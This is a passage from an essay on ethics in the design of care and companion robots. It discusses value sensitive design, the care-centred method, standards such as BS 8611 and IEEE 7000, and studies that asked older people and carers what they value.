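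*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) explains that a designer can also work up the chain by taking any requirement and asking why the team is pursuing it. If a robot reports every missed dose to a health plan, the reason might be the patient's health or the plan's costs, and the team should know which.

However, designers cannot deduce a requirement from a value. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* quotes van de Poel's remark that the process "is hardly deductive", because designers can specify the same value in more than one way. For example, the value of animal welfare does not determine whether the requirement should be 1,100 or 1,200 square centimetres.

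The choice of definition matters as much as the choice of number. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and shows how each would change a health app. They would also change Annie's robot. If privacy means secrecy, the robot should record as little as possible about her refusals and delete it soon. If it means control, Annie should decide who learns what and be able to change her mind. If it means that information should flow only where it is appropriate, the robot might tell her nurse, but not her daughter, about a refusal, and the designers would have to build in that distinction.

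Autonomy also has to be turned into design requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on connected farming, translates it into the norm that a system should not steer users' decisions. The resulting requirements include always showing the available options with their pros and cons.

The table below applies the chain to Annie's medicine reminder. The settings are invented, and another team could defend different ones.

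| Value | Norm for reminders at home | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The robot must not wear down a competent adult who refuses a medicine. | After a refusal, the robot offers "later", "not today" and "talk to someone". It raises that dose again only if she chooses "later". |
| Autonomy | Annie decides how the robot treats her. | She can change the reminders herself. A relative's change takes effect only if she approves it. |
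| Health | Someone who can judge the danger must hear of a risky gap in time. | At set-up, the prescriber marks each medicine as low or high risk. If the robot has recorded no dose of a high-risk medicine two hours after it was due, it alerts the nurse. |
| Privacy | Medical details go to those who treat her, and to others only with her permission. | Annie agrees to the nurse's alerts at set-up. Alerts to family stay off unless she turns them on. The robot does not name a medicine when it detects a guest. |

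Annie would have the final say on whether to take a blood-pressure tablet in the low-risk class. If she refused insulin, the robot would stop discussing it with her but alert the nurse two hours after the dose was due.

The values can still conflict, for instance if Annie refuses to let the robot alert anyone about her insulin. Van de Poel describes four ways to handle such conflicts. The team could put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, much as the calculating robot does. It could set a minimum for each value, for example by offering insulin reminders only to people who accept a safety check. It could specify a value differently, so that the alert asks the nurse to ring Annie without mentioning a medicine. Or it could look for a new design that avoids the conflict. A robot that asked Annie why she was refusing and offered to call a pharmacist might solve the problem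 if she was refusing only because her tablets had changed colour.

Sometimes the conflict is between people, as when Annie's daughter wants to hear about every missed dose and Annie does not want her to. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may favour whoever has more power, which could easily be the relative who pays for the robot. But people can agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it. Annie might accept alerts to the nurse because they keep her daughter out of the matter, and her daughter might accept them because somebody will check on her mother.

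### Settings compared with calculation

A robot that calculates could handle the insulin in the same way, since EthEl also notifies an overseer when the risk of harm grows, but it would reach the decision differently.

| | Reminder with fixed settings | Robot that calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The design team, the prescriber and Annie | The robot, using weights or example cases that people supplied |
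| When | During design and at set-up | When Annie refuses |
| What others can inspect | The settings and any recorded reasons for them | The duties, weights or learned principle, and the data for that case |

Both approaches contain numbers that somebody had to choose, and the two-hour limit is as arbitrary as the penalty for calling Annie's daughter in the earlier calculation. But few patients could say how many units their independence should be worth, whereas Annie and her nurse can understand the two-hour limit and object to it, and a tester can check it by waiting two hours.

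Fixed settings are less adaptable. If Annie's sister died this morning, the reminder will respond to her refusal as it would to any other. A robot that calculates what to do could do better only if it had information about the death and a way to weigh it.

Tests of the settings can confirm that the alert reaches the nurse, but not that the robot respects Annie's autonomy. Van de Poel concedes that there are no good methods yet for validating whether a design embeds its intended values. He also finds few good examples of teams that applied the approach to several values from start to finish and had the result systematically evaluated. Deriving requirements from values is therefore more useful for letting others criticize a team's reasoning than for proving that reasoning right.

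### The missing foundation

Critics say the method gives a team no standard for judging that reasoning. A utilitarian might want the robot to report every missed blood-pressure tablet if this would prevent enough strokes. The table leaves the final decision to Annie instead, but nothing in the chain from value to requirement shows that the utilitarian is wrong. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists the inability to justify such trade-offs as one of the three most prominent challenges to value sensitive design.

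Manders-Huits and Zimmer ask a team to make clear at the start whose moral framework it is using and what normative position it takes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this demand, as they understand it. They argue that the relevant theory depends on the product, its stage of development and its context of use, and that an ethicist who commits to one framework can no longer offer designers alternative viewpoints. Some critics complain that value sensitive design has no moral basis, and others that it assumes universal values. Van de Poel also thinks that a method for people who disagree about values should not commit to one theory.

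This is a good answer to anyone who wants a single theory for every product. The robots in the previous section show how much can go wrong when programmers have to pick one. But Manders-Huits and Zimmer would accept less than that, an "organic, emergent" framework that takes shape during the project, as long as the team says that this is its starting point. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not explain why a pragmatic ethicist could not adopt such a framework and say so.

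Their reply also leaves open how the team should choose once it has heard the alternatives. An engineer could listen to the argument from rights, pick the option that benefits the majority because it is cheaper, and still have followed the procedure. The ethicist also has influence, by selecting which viewpoints the team hears. A team could partly answer the objection by recording its reason for each requirement, so that outsiders could dispute it.

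Another solution is to add a moral theory suited to one field. Van Wynsberghe does this herself in her care-centred version of value sensitive design for healthcare robots, which *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* cites as an example. So at least one of the two authors thinks a foundation can be useful when the domain is narrow enough.

### Rules for makers

Public bodies have also written rules for the people who make robots. In 2010 the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) brought together a group of experts who rewrote Asimov's idea for designers, builders and users. Their five principles, published the following year, can be paraphrased as follows:

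- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Makers should not use a deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
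- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

These principles apply to Annie's robot even if its software contains no moral concepts, because a robot does not have to interpret them. But they are broad, and a designer who accepts all five still has to decide how often the robot may remind Annie.

A British standard, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (BS 8611, 2023), offers a more detailed procedure. Safety engineers ordinarily list the ways a machine could injure someone, assess the risks and change the design to reduce them. The standard extends this to ethical hazards, which include psychological and social as well as physical harm. For Annie, a physical hazard might be tripping over the robot, a psychological one might be humiliation in front of a guest, and a social one might be fewer visits from her daughter because the robot was keeping watch.

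BSI published the first edition in 2016 and replaced it on 27 March 2023 with the present edition, which updated the sections that help users identify ethical risks. The standard covers a robot's whole life, so a company should consider what happens when it shuts down its servers. The standard is guidance, however. Treating a harm as a hazard also works best when everyone agrees that it is a harm, and an alert to Annie's daughter might be a hazard to Annie's privacy while protecting her from another hazard.

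IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, resembles van de Poel's chain more closely. In its process, a team describes how people will use a system, identifies and ranks the values at stake, derives requirements from them and keeps a record linking the two. A joint international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, followed in 2022. The standard does not prescribe which values should take priority, and compliance does not certify that a product is ethical.

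To find values, the team examines the product through several moral theories. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports this practice with an empirical study, which concluded that different theories encourage different perspectives on a technology. Using several theories helps the team find values it would have missed, but does not help it rank them.

### Ethics on the workshop floor

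The effect of such rules depends on what engineers do at work. For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, Sorenson (2019) spent five months with the people developing an industrial robot workstation in Denmark. She observed them in workshops and meetings, interviewed them, and had them map the machine's components to learn how each person thought about it.

Most of them considered ethics important but did not see it as part of their job. A robotics engineer who oversaw development at his institute said ethics was something you mark off as "not relevant", since a machine that met the safety rules was ethical. Others also equated ethics with physical safety, or with the question of whether to automate a job at all, which they believed somebody had settled before the project reached them.

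Sorenson instead saw the team make and revise decisions throughout development. The team repeatedly discussed and changed even the type of lights that gave the operators information. These discussions were always about how the machine functioned and never about its effect on the people who would work with it. An ethicist who attended only the opening meetings of a project like this would miss most of the decisions. For example, the number of reminders a companion robot gives might come up in a meeting about notification sounds.

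The engineers recognised moral problems more readily once Sorenson told them stories from other projects. One engineer recalled workers who sabotaged a welding robot because it had taken over the welds that earned them extra pay. Another had helped to automate the entry of measurements for bending sheet metal. Three years later, the workers were still typing the numbers by hand because they felt this was where their skill added value. Both engineers acknowledged that thinking about the workers beforehand might have prevented the trouble.

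This complicates van Wynsberghe and Robbins's case for the ethicist. The engineers lacked training in ethics, as the two would expect, but a few stories were enough to get them thinking about their own designs. Sorenson concludes that ethnographers, researchers who study a group by spending time with it, could do much of this work by bringing users' experiences into the team's discussions. As an ethnographer, she has a stake in that conclusion, and she studied only one project, which built a robot for factories. Her observations of how the team made decisions are better supported than her proposed remedy, which she did not test on a finished product.

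Awareness did not make the engineers feel responsible. The software developers passed responsibility to the system integrators, who passed it to the customer, who passed it to the government. "The man with the money decides," said one consultant. The reminder settings proposed for Annie could lead to similar blame-shifting. If the nurse never hears about a missed dose, the manufacturer can blame the prescriber for marking the medicine as low risk, and the prescriber can blame the manufacturer for offering only two classes.

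## The care-centred view: judging a robot by the practice it enters

*Designing Robots for Care* (Van Wynsberghe, 2012) presents a method for healthcare robots called care centered value-sensitive design. The method begins with the people whom Sorenson's engineers left out of their discussions. A team that follows it studies the care a robot will become part of before judging the robot, because the same machine can help in one setting and do damage in another.

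The method also addresses the complaint that value sensitive design gives a team no moral standard. Van Wynsberghe takes her standard from care ethics, a tradition that began with feminist philosophers such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings. Care ethicists start from relationships between particular people and the needs that arise in them, whereas utilitarians start from consequences and Kantians from duties. Van Wynsberghe accepts that someone could build a similar method on utilitarian or Kantian ethics.

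Van Wynsberghe's central concept is the care practice, meaning the attitudes, actions and interactions through which people give care in a particular setting. *Understanding the complexity of care in context* gives the example of bathing a patient, in which the carer draws a curtain round the bed, chats with the patient, and gets the water to the right temperature. A hospital's mission statement can promise privacy, but the patient only has it once the carer draws the curtain. The bath also builds trust, which the patient will need later to be honest about symptoms or to accept a medicine.

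### Tronto's four elements

To say what makes a practice good care, van Wynsberghe relies on the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four phases and matched each with a moral element. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, explain them as follows:

- *Attentiveness* belongs to "caring about", when someone notices a need. Tronto regards ignoring others as a form of moral evil.
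- *Responsibility* belongs to "caring for", when a person or institution takes on the job of meeting the need.
- *Competence* belongs to "caregiving", the work itself. Good intentions are not enough if the carer lacks the skill or the resources.
- *Responsiveness* belongs to "care receiving", when the carer finds out how the person experienced the care. The carer may have misread the need, and new needs may have appeared.

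Van Wynsberghe calls the fourth element reciprocity, to stress that the person receiving care takes an active part in it. Annie's care therefore continues after she has been given her tablet. If she says that yesterday's dose made her sick, her need has changed, and a carer who only repeats the reminder is not responding to her.

A team can use the elements to decide where to look for damage, but not to rank one kind of damage against another. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, treats roles, relationships and responsibilities as a starting point, after which the team must still weigh consequences and duties. Care ethics therefore gives the team a shorter, better-argued list of values but does not settle the hardest part of the judgement.

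### Studying the practice before the robot

A team using the method analyses five things. The *context* is the place, such as a hospital ward or a private home, with its resources and routines. The *practice* is the activity, such as lifting, feeding or playing a game. The *actors* are everyone and everything involved, including machines. The *type of robot* depends on whether it assists carers, enables them to do more, or replaces them. Finally, the team examines how the four *moral elements* appear in the practice.

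Suppose, in an invented version of Annie's case, that she has no robot yet and her daughter rings every morning to ask about the tablets. The team visits and describes this practice as it is, including its faults, to see whether a robot would help at all. It then looks for the four elements. The daughter is attentive, because she can hear in her mother's voice when Annie has slept badly. She has taken responsibility for the call, but her competence is limited because she sometimes forgets and cannot see whether Annie swallows the tablet. Annie can complain about the tablets and get an answer, which makes the practice reciprocal.

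The team describes the robot's appearance and capabilities only at this stage. If no prototype exists, it uses what it has learned about the practice to work out what the robot should be able to do. Annie's robot will announce each dose on time and record her reply.

The team then describes the morning again with the robot in it. Ideally it watches the robot in use, but with an early prototype it has to reason from the intended use. Annie now gets her reminders on time, but her daughter no longer has a reason to ring, so nobody hears that Annie slept badly. By comparing the two descriptions, the team can see this loss, which no test of the reminder would detect. The settings proposed earlier for Annie's reminders would not have prevented it, because they govern only what the robot does.

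The last step is to make recommendations. Early in development, the team might have the robot offer to call the daughter after the morning dose. If the robot is already on sale, the team may have to advise the family or the care service instead. The team can repeat the later steps with each new prototype.

In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, van Wynsberghe (2013) used the method to plan the "wee-bot", a new robot for collecting urine samples. The robot waits for cues from a nurse before moving on to the next part of its task, so the nurse has to stay present and attentive.

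### Lifting a patient

Van Wynsberghe's fullest example is lifting a patient out of bed in a nursing home. The nurse already uses a remote-controlled mechanical lift, which raises the patient so high that the two cannot make eye contact. They do not touch during the lift, and the nurse watches the remote control. Any new robot therefore has to improve on this practice, not on an ideal of two people in close contact.

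Van Wynsberghe compares two robots with the lift. RI-MAN, from Japan's Riken institute, lifts the patient by itself. HAL, made by Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears and that takes some of the patient's weight. She judges that RI-MAN takes over all four elements, and the table shows what that would require of the robot.

| Element | Mechanical lift | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
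| Attentiveness | The nurse divides her attention between the patient and the remote control. | The robot must notice pain or fear. | The nurse and the patient attend to each other. |
| Responsibility | The nurse and the lift share it. The patient trusts the lift because of the nurse and the institution. | The robot must take charge of the lift. | The nurse and the robot share it. |
| Competence | The lift gets the angle, speed and duration right, but has no social skill. | The robot must handle the patient well, physically and socially. | The nurse masters the robot, and the robot masters part of the lifting. |
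| Reciprocity | The nurse can tell whether the lift has worked, but the machine cannot. | The robot must register how the patient responds. | The nurse and the patient respond to each other. |

Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes. With RI-MAN, the patient learns to trust a machine, and may not trust the human carer later when it matters. She leaves open whether RI-MAN might be acceptable at home. It might be, partly because a person who lives alone could get up when they liked, without waiting for a nurse.

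The argument about trust is plausible, but she offers no observations of patients with either robot. Her favourable judgement of HAL also holds only if the nurse's attention goes to the patient. Tampere University reports that nurses worried that patients, especially those with dementia, might grab an exoskeleton vest, and that wearing one could make nurses look like robots. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a patient's relative feared that a nurse might communicate more with a robot than with the patient. These are expectations too, but they show how a robot judged best in theory could lose its advantage on the ward.

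### Is the result what matters, or the activity?

If every lift is a chance to build trust, the method seems to count against almost any robot that takes over a carer's work. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) avoid this conclusion by asking what the point of an activity is, a test they borrow from the debate on human enhancement. The point of a *goal-directed* activity is a result outside it. Most people drive to get somewhere, and a surgeon operates to restore a patient's health. The point of a *practice-oriented* activity lies mainly in doing it, as when someone runs round a track and ends up where she started, or when friends chat over a drink, wanting more than to exchange information.

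Most activities are both goal-directed and practice-oriented, and which aspect stands out depends on how closely people describe them. Described broadly, lifting moves a patient safely from a bed to a wheelchair. A closer description would add that a vulnerable person is learning whether she can trust her carer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe therefore divide activities into portions. They think a robot may do the goal-directed portion as long as it does not also take over a role or responsibility that belongs to the practice-oriented portion.

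A robot can fetch Annie's medicine and pass this test, as long as her nurse still has the time and a reason to come and talk with her. The errand is meant to get the right tablet to Annie's chair by the right time, and the tablet works the same whoever carries it. Hospital nurses in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* took a similar view of small errands, and thought patients would be happier if a robot brought them water without delay. But a nurse who brings the tablet may also notice that Annie looks pale, and ask how she felt after yesterday's dose.

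Keeping Annie company is much closer to the chat between friends. A robot can handle some goal-directed parts, such as placing a video call or setting out a game, but the rest is time spent together, which under the test should probably be left to people. But a robot companion is not always wrong. In the sports cases the test comes from, a technology is objectionable if it restricts something valuable about the activity. A robot would do that if it gave Annie's daughter an excuse to stay away, but not if it talked to Annie on an evening when nobody would have come.

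The test also depends on who describes the activity. Annie may want company for its own sake, while a health plan may pay for it because less lonely members cost less to treat. Under the health plan's description, company is a means to a result, and a robot could provide it as appropriately as it delivers a pill. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe ask people to state all of an activity's purposes, which would at least make the disagreement visible. Their argument is most persuasive when one purpose clearly dominates, which isn't true of company paid for by an insurer.

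### From hospitals to homes

The method was made for robots that help nurses, and a robot companion in a private flat may have no nurse to help. In 2016, van Wynsberghe extended it to service robots, which work outside factories in homes, shops, offices and farms. To use the method, she required that the robot already be part of a care practice and that the practice meet two requirements.

To count as care, a practice must respond to a need, meaning something a person must have to survive or be well. A person needs water but only wants beer, so a robot bartender falls outside the method. The practice must also meet the need through a reciprocal interaction in which the person receiving care takes part intentionally. Needs differ between people and change from hour to hour, so the carer relies on that person to express them. A robot that dances for an audience fails this test because it doesn't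 attend to the needs of anyone watching. A robot that picks tomatoes also fails, because a tomato cannot intentionally show that it is ripe.

Her favourite example of a reciprocal interaction is a cow that walks to a milking robot to relieve its swollen udder. The cow acts with intention and the robot responds. She says that a baby who stops crying when fed does not yet take part in one, by her definition, although the baby deserves care. This definition is awkward because it might also exclude someone with advanced dementia who can no longer convey what she needs. Paro's makers designed the robot for places where such people live. The method would then not apply to some of the people whose robots most need scrutiny.

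Companionship at home meets the first requirement on any theory of well-being that counts company as a need. Van Wynsberghe does not choose a theory, but few people would leave company out. The second requirement is harder to apply. Anthony Niemiec, the widower in Beacon, clearly does his part when he tells ElliQ to leave him alone for a while. Whether ElliQ does its part depends on how strictly one reads the requirement. Van Wynsberghe writes that carer and receiver both "engage with intention", which would exclude a robot without intentions. But her milking robot only responds to the cow, and she lists Jibo, a home robot that reads bedtime stories to children, among the robots her method can evaluate. The looser reading fits her examples better, and ElliQ qualifies under it.

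Qualifying only means that the method applies. Van Wynsberghe distinguishes four effects a robot can have on reciprocity. It can leave the exchange between people undiminished, enhance it, impede it, or become a partner in its own exchange with a person. She says designers of new robots should aim for one of the first two. ElliQ meets this aim when it connects an owner with relatives. But a robot companion's main function is to be a partner itself, which in 2016 she expected only from future machines with more artificial intelligence. She proposed judging those robots case by case, so her method gives designers the least guidance on ElliQ's role as a partner, which is what makes it a companion.

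There may also be no earlier practice to compare with. If nobody used to visit, the robot creates a new practice, which the team can judge only by the four elements. ElliQ might do fairly well on attentiveness, since it detects when someone is in the room and adjusts its suggestions. Responsibility is a greater problem, because somebody has to keep meeting the need that the robot has begun to meet. When Embodied closed, no company was left to do this for Moxie's owners.

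### How much testing the method has had

In *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024) knew of no empirical study that had followed van Wynsberghe's method in the twelve years since she proposed it, although researchers had cited it, extended it or used it to build other frameworks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because designers find it hard to predict how a robot will affect a care setting, and older people and carers often know too little about robots to help designers do so before they have seen one at work. The fourth step of the method depends on such predictions.

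Vetter and colleagues tried to close the gap with a field study in Austria. They accompanied seven care workers for between four and eight hours each and interviewed six. They also turned the parts of van Wynsberghe's framework into a set of cards, and three pairs of one care worker and one care-home resident used the cards to discuss good care. The researchers drew their list of values from what participants said rather than from Tronto's elements, in case people's experience did not fit categories fixed beforehand.

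Some of the results do fit the four elements. Participants described good care as building trust through routines and as mutual emotional support. But they also talked about how care workers look after themselves, which has no obvious place among the elements. The study demonstrates the method's early steps well, but it involved no robot, and the researchers explored possible effects by writing six short fictional scenes. Because only three residents took part, it also provides more evidence of what carers value than of what residents value.

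Yuan and colleagues applied Tronto's elements to 18 published studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care. Robots sometimes improved care, but they could not match human carers' attentiveness, and they could add to staff's burden and restrict staff's freedom to care well. This evidence comes from real robots and residents, but it does not cover private homes or robot animals, so it has little direct bearing on ElliQ or Paro.

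Others object to the theory behind the method. Autonomy is not among the four elements, although it is central to Annie's refusal. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) critically examine van Wynsberghe's reliance on Tronto and want to combine care practices with principles. Van Wynsberghe's later work with Santoni de Sio already partly does this by drawing on several philosophical traditions and including patients' dignity and moral autonomy among the values a team should consider.

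### The carer's side of care

In *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices*, Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024) argue that van Wynsberghe pays too little attention to how emotional work affects the people paid to do it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term *emotional labour* for how workers manage their own feelings to make customers feel a certain way, using flight attendants as her original example. In care work, it is part of doing the job well, and many carers find it the most rewarding part. One aide told an earlier researcher that she stayed only for the satisfaction, "because there's no money in it".

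That satisfaction makes exploitation harder to see. An employer can rely on carers' attachment to the people they look after while keeping pay low and schedules chaotic. Liedo and colleagues explain this with Tronto's idea of *privileged irresponsibility*, in which people with more power can leave care to others and treat it as none of their concern. A lifting robot might spare a nurse's back, and the nursing home might then give her more patients to comfort in the same shift. Judged by the lifting table, the robot would still look good, because each patient would have an attentive nurse during the lift.

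Van Wynsberghe could reply that her method already covers much of this. The context includes the resources and routines of the place, and the comparison of scenarios includes shifts in roles and responsibilities, so a careful team would notice the extra patients. Liedo and colleagues acknowledge her attention to context and to the bond between nurse and patient, but point out that she uses only the four phases in Tronto's earlier work. In 2013 Tronto added a fifth, "caring with", which concerns citizens' shared responsibility for dividing care fairly.

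Adding that phase would help a team see the problem, but changing a robot's design cannot raise a nurse's wages. Liedo and colleagues are therefore right that a method confined to design cannot deal with exploitation. Employers and governments have to remedy it. Their argument concerns paid carers, but a similar question arises in families, where somebody has to do the checking that a Hyodol doll makes possible.

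### Making the method usable by engineers

Until recently, engineers had few tools for following van Wynsberghe's steps. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) blames a lack of skill rather than a lack of goodwill. He worked at the robotics company Heemskerk Innovative Technology on software that helps a mobile robot called Tiago move among people without crowding or startling them. He applied all six steps of the method, from studying the care setting to evaluating the robot's behaviour, and met three obstacles.

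In interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers, the two groups understood the same care values differently. Landuyt responded with a "prospective value hierarchy", which translates care values into technical constraints, much as van de Poel's chain goes from a value to a requirement. For a moving robot, a value such as attentiveness must become measurable, and Landuyt's measures include intrusions into personal space and the jerkiness of motion.

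The next obstacle was that van Wynsberghe's method doesn't cover the months in which engineers build the robot. The team describes the robot's capabilities and then places it in the practice. Landuyt added a development phase, based on ordinary engineering procedure, in which engineers record technical trade-offs as ethical decisions so that they don't disappear into default settings. For instance, the software that steers the robot chooses a path by adding up penalties, and someone has to decide how much weight each penalty gets. Landuyt calls these weights the "magic numbers" of ethics.

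Finally, 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, compared versions of the robot's behaviour. They judged the same behaviour differently in different care settings. This supports van Wynsberghe's insistence on context and is also the most troublesome result for anyone who sells the same robot to many customers.

The engineers who took part said the tools helped them turn what they knew from experience into a formal process. This is encouraging and partly answers the complaint that nobody had tried the method. But the evidence comes from one company and one function, and Landuyt lists an uneven technical comparison among his study's limitations. The engineers' approval shows that the tools are useful to them, as a pragmatic ethics requires, but not that anyone received better care.

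The care-centred view would be harder to apply to a robot companion. A team can watch Tiago in the corridors of a care home and adjust its path for that building. Intuition Robotics cannot send an ethicist to every home that takes an ElliQ, and the care practice in each home changes when a daughter moves away or a husband dies. The company can study a few homes closely and leave some settings open for the others, but then the owner has to do much of the adjusting.

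## Whether asking users tells designers what to build

If owners have to do much of the adjusting, a company could begin by asking them what they want. Two research projects did this with older people who had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that is more than usual for their age but leaves them largely able to manage daily life. Cornet (2013), a gerontologist who served as the ethics expert for both projects, describes them in *Robot companions and ethics*.

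The European project CompanionAble ran from 2008 to 2012 and combined a mobile robot with a smart home (Schroeter, Huijnen and colleagues, 2013). QuoVADis was its French counterpart. Both teams wanted to help people with mild cognitive impairment stay in their homes and to support the relatives who looked after them.

The ethical process that Cornet describes follows the ordinary stages of product development. The teams brought in the robots' intended users, assessed and ranked their main needs and wishes, and used the ranking to write specifications. They then tested the robots' performance. Gross, Bley and colleagues (2012) say that the CompanionAble team also had a commercial reason to put users at the centre from the start, which was to overcome barriers to entering the market.

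In *Challenges for Service Robots*, Korchut, Szklener and colleagues (2017) held focus groups in Poland and Spain and used them to write surveys for patients, caregivers and medical staff. They then sorted the needs into high, medium and low priority by the frequency of the responses. Engineers who cannot build everything need a list like this. But a need vital to only a few people can end up near the bottom, and a need nobody mentions will not appear.

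Cornet did not think that consulting users settled the ethics. He discussed the difficulty of assessing risks, judging whether a robot is acceptable and useful, respecting intimacy and dignity, balancing freedom against security, and setting limits to artificial intelligence. After a discussion with French and Japanese experts at a symposium in Toulouse in March 2011, he called for a new ethical approach that would go beyond existing rules to cover both the design of robots and their social status. The usual rules of research ethics, such as informed consent, protect the people who try out a prototype, but they do not determine whether the finished robot should report a user's fall to their daughter.

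### Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis

Another European project, ACCOMPANY, asked older people about conflicts of exactly this kind. Its robot, Care-O-bot 3, was for people who needed some support at home but had no significant cognitive impairment. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, started from five values they had taken from philosophical work: autonomy, independence, safety, social connectedness, and enablement, which means helping people to do things for themselves. They expected these values to conflict, so they wrote four scenarios about people living with a robot:

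- Marie resists the robot's attempts to get her walking, and the robot could tell a health professional.
- Frank does not want to go online, where he could meet other people on a fishing forum.
- Nina is rude to people, and the robot could encourage better manners by expecting politeness itself.
- Louis does not want the robot to alert anyone when he falls, and he likes to gamble online.

The project held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Draper and colleagues report on the nine groups of older people, which had 55 members. Family and professional carers made up the other 12 groups.

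The older people often said that it was the householder's life and that nobody should treat an adult like a child, though they did not use the word "autonomy". Many thought Louis was entitled to try to get up by himself after a fall, but they were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call for help. They disagreed about how serious the danger had to be before the robot should override him. They also disagreed about his gambling, and many said his money was his own.

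Participants were more willing to compromise Marie's privacy than her autonomy. Some were content for health professionals to see data about her walking, and some thought that by accepting the robot she had agreed to cooperate with it. One British participant thought so only on the assumption that nobody had told Marie to either take the robot or go into care.

Participants also looked for compromises, such as having the robot let Marie finish what she was watching and take her for a walk an hour and a half later. Some would have gone beyond persuasion with Frank. A French participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would come across the forum by chance.

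Nina's case shows how much users' answers depend on where researchers ask. The Dutch groups placed a much higher value on politeness, even towards a robot, and were more willing to have the robot encourage it. Some participants elsewhere found the idea infantilising. A company that consulted only Dutch users might build a robot that many British and French users would resent.

All the groups approved of reminders, including reminders to take medicine. Draper and colleagues suggest this is because reminders help people carry out their own plans. That supports reminding Annie, but not repeating the reminder once she has refused.

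### Different worries from the ethicists'

Pino, Boulay and colleagues (2015), in *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, compared three groups in the Paris area: ten people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), seven who cared for someone with dementia, and eight healthy older adults. The 25 participants watched a demonstration of a robot with a touch screen, completed a questionnaire and took part in one of seven small group discussions.

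After adjusting for group size, the researchers found that 56% of the remarks about privacy came from people with MCI, 28% from healthy older adults and 16% from caregivers. These are shares of remarks, so they do not show how many people were worried. People with MCI still wanted fall detectors and emergency calls, as long as these did not use video. But a 58-year-old caregiver wanted a camera in the robot to check on their mother at night, and thought safety should come before privacy.

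Only people with MCI raised the risk of stigma. One feared others would think that a person with a robot was not worth human company. Healthy older adults made 47.9% of the remarks about dignity, mostly because they disliked robots that looked like people or animals. Participants who were ready to use a robot discussed ethical issues more than those who were not, which suggests that the worries were not just a way of expressing dislike of robots.

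Younger adults worried less, at least about robot pets. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition who had just handled Paro and three other robot animals. Their average age was 28, and 79% had older relatives. In answer to an open question, 40 of them (60%) reported no ethical concerns about giving such robots to older people. Twenty (30%) had some concern. Seven mentioned reduced human contact and four mentioned deception, which philosophers have discussed at length. The visitors then rated seven issues from 1, not at all a concern, to 7, very much a concern:

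| Issue | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Unequal access for people with less money | 4.72 |
| Use of robots for carers' convenience | 3.98 |
| Infantilising older people | 3.45 |
| Deception | 3.44 |
| Reduced human contact | 3.06 |
| Injury or harm | 2.38 |
| Privacy | 2.17 |

Only unequal access scored above the scale's midpoint of 4. Bradwell and colleagues put the midpoint at 3.5, which places carers' convenience above it too. Thirty-nine visitors (58%) would have bought a robot for an older relative, and cost was a common reason for not wanting one.

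Bradwell and colleagues conclude that the concerns ethicists raise are unlikely to stop families from using companion robots. This is plausible for robot pets, but a concern can matter without stopping a sale, and the respondents were possible buyers rather than the people who would live with the robots. Privacy may have come last partly because a toy cat, unlike a Hyodol doll, does not send information to anyone. The wording of the questions also affected the results, since reduced human contact was the most common concern in the open answers but came fifth in the ratings. Bradwell and colleagues acknowledge that low concern might show a need to make people more aware of the issues.

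### Asking more people, or other people

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) interviewed a wider group at a Swiss nursing home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The interviews were about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. Interviewees described what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, then chose the three most important values for each task from 14 cards.

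The researchers ended up with 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. One of these eight, individuality, was the second most frequently mentioned value. Calmness was on the cards, but its importance surprised the researchers. People wanted a robot that would not rush or startle frail residents, and an engineer can design for that.

Competence came up most often, and autonomy much less. Zhong and Schmiedel think this may be because autonomy mattered mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety mattered throughout. If so, the counts partly measure how many of the robot's tasks involve a value. A team that ranked values by number of mentions would rank autonomy low, although autonomy could be the deciding value in the most serious case.

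Researchers sometimes consult people who are not the intended users. Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues (2025), in *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety*, held a workshop about a robot for people with an intense fear of being judged by others. The eight participants, mostly academic researchers who work on technology for mental healthcare, discussed Tim, an invented doctoral student who uses a robot to rehearse conversations. They gave high importance to the risk of addiction and low importance to shame, though someone with Tim's condition might well have done the reverse.

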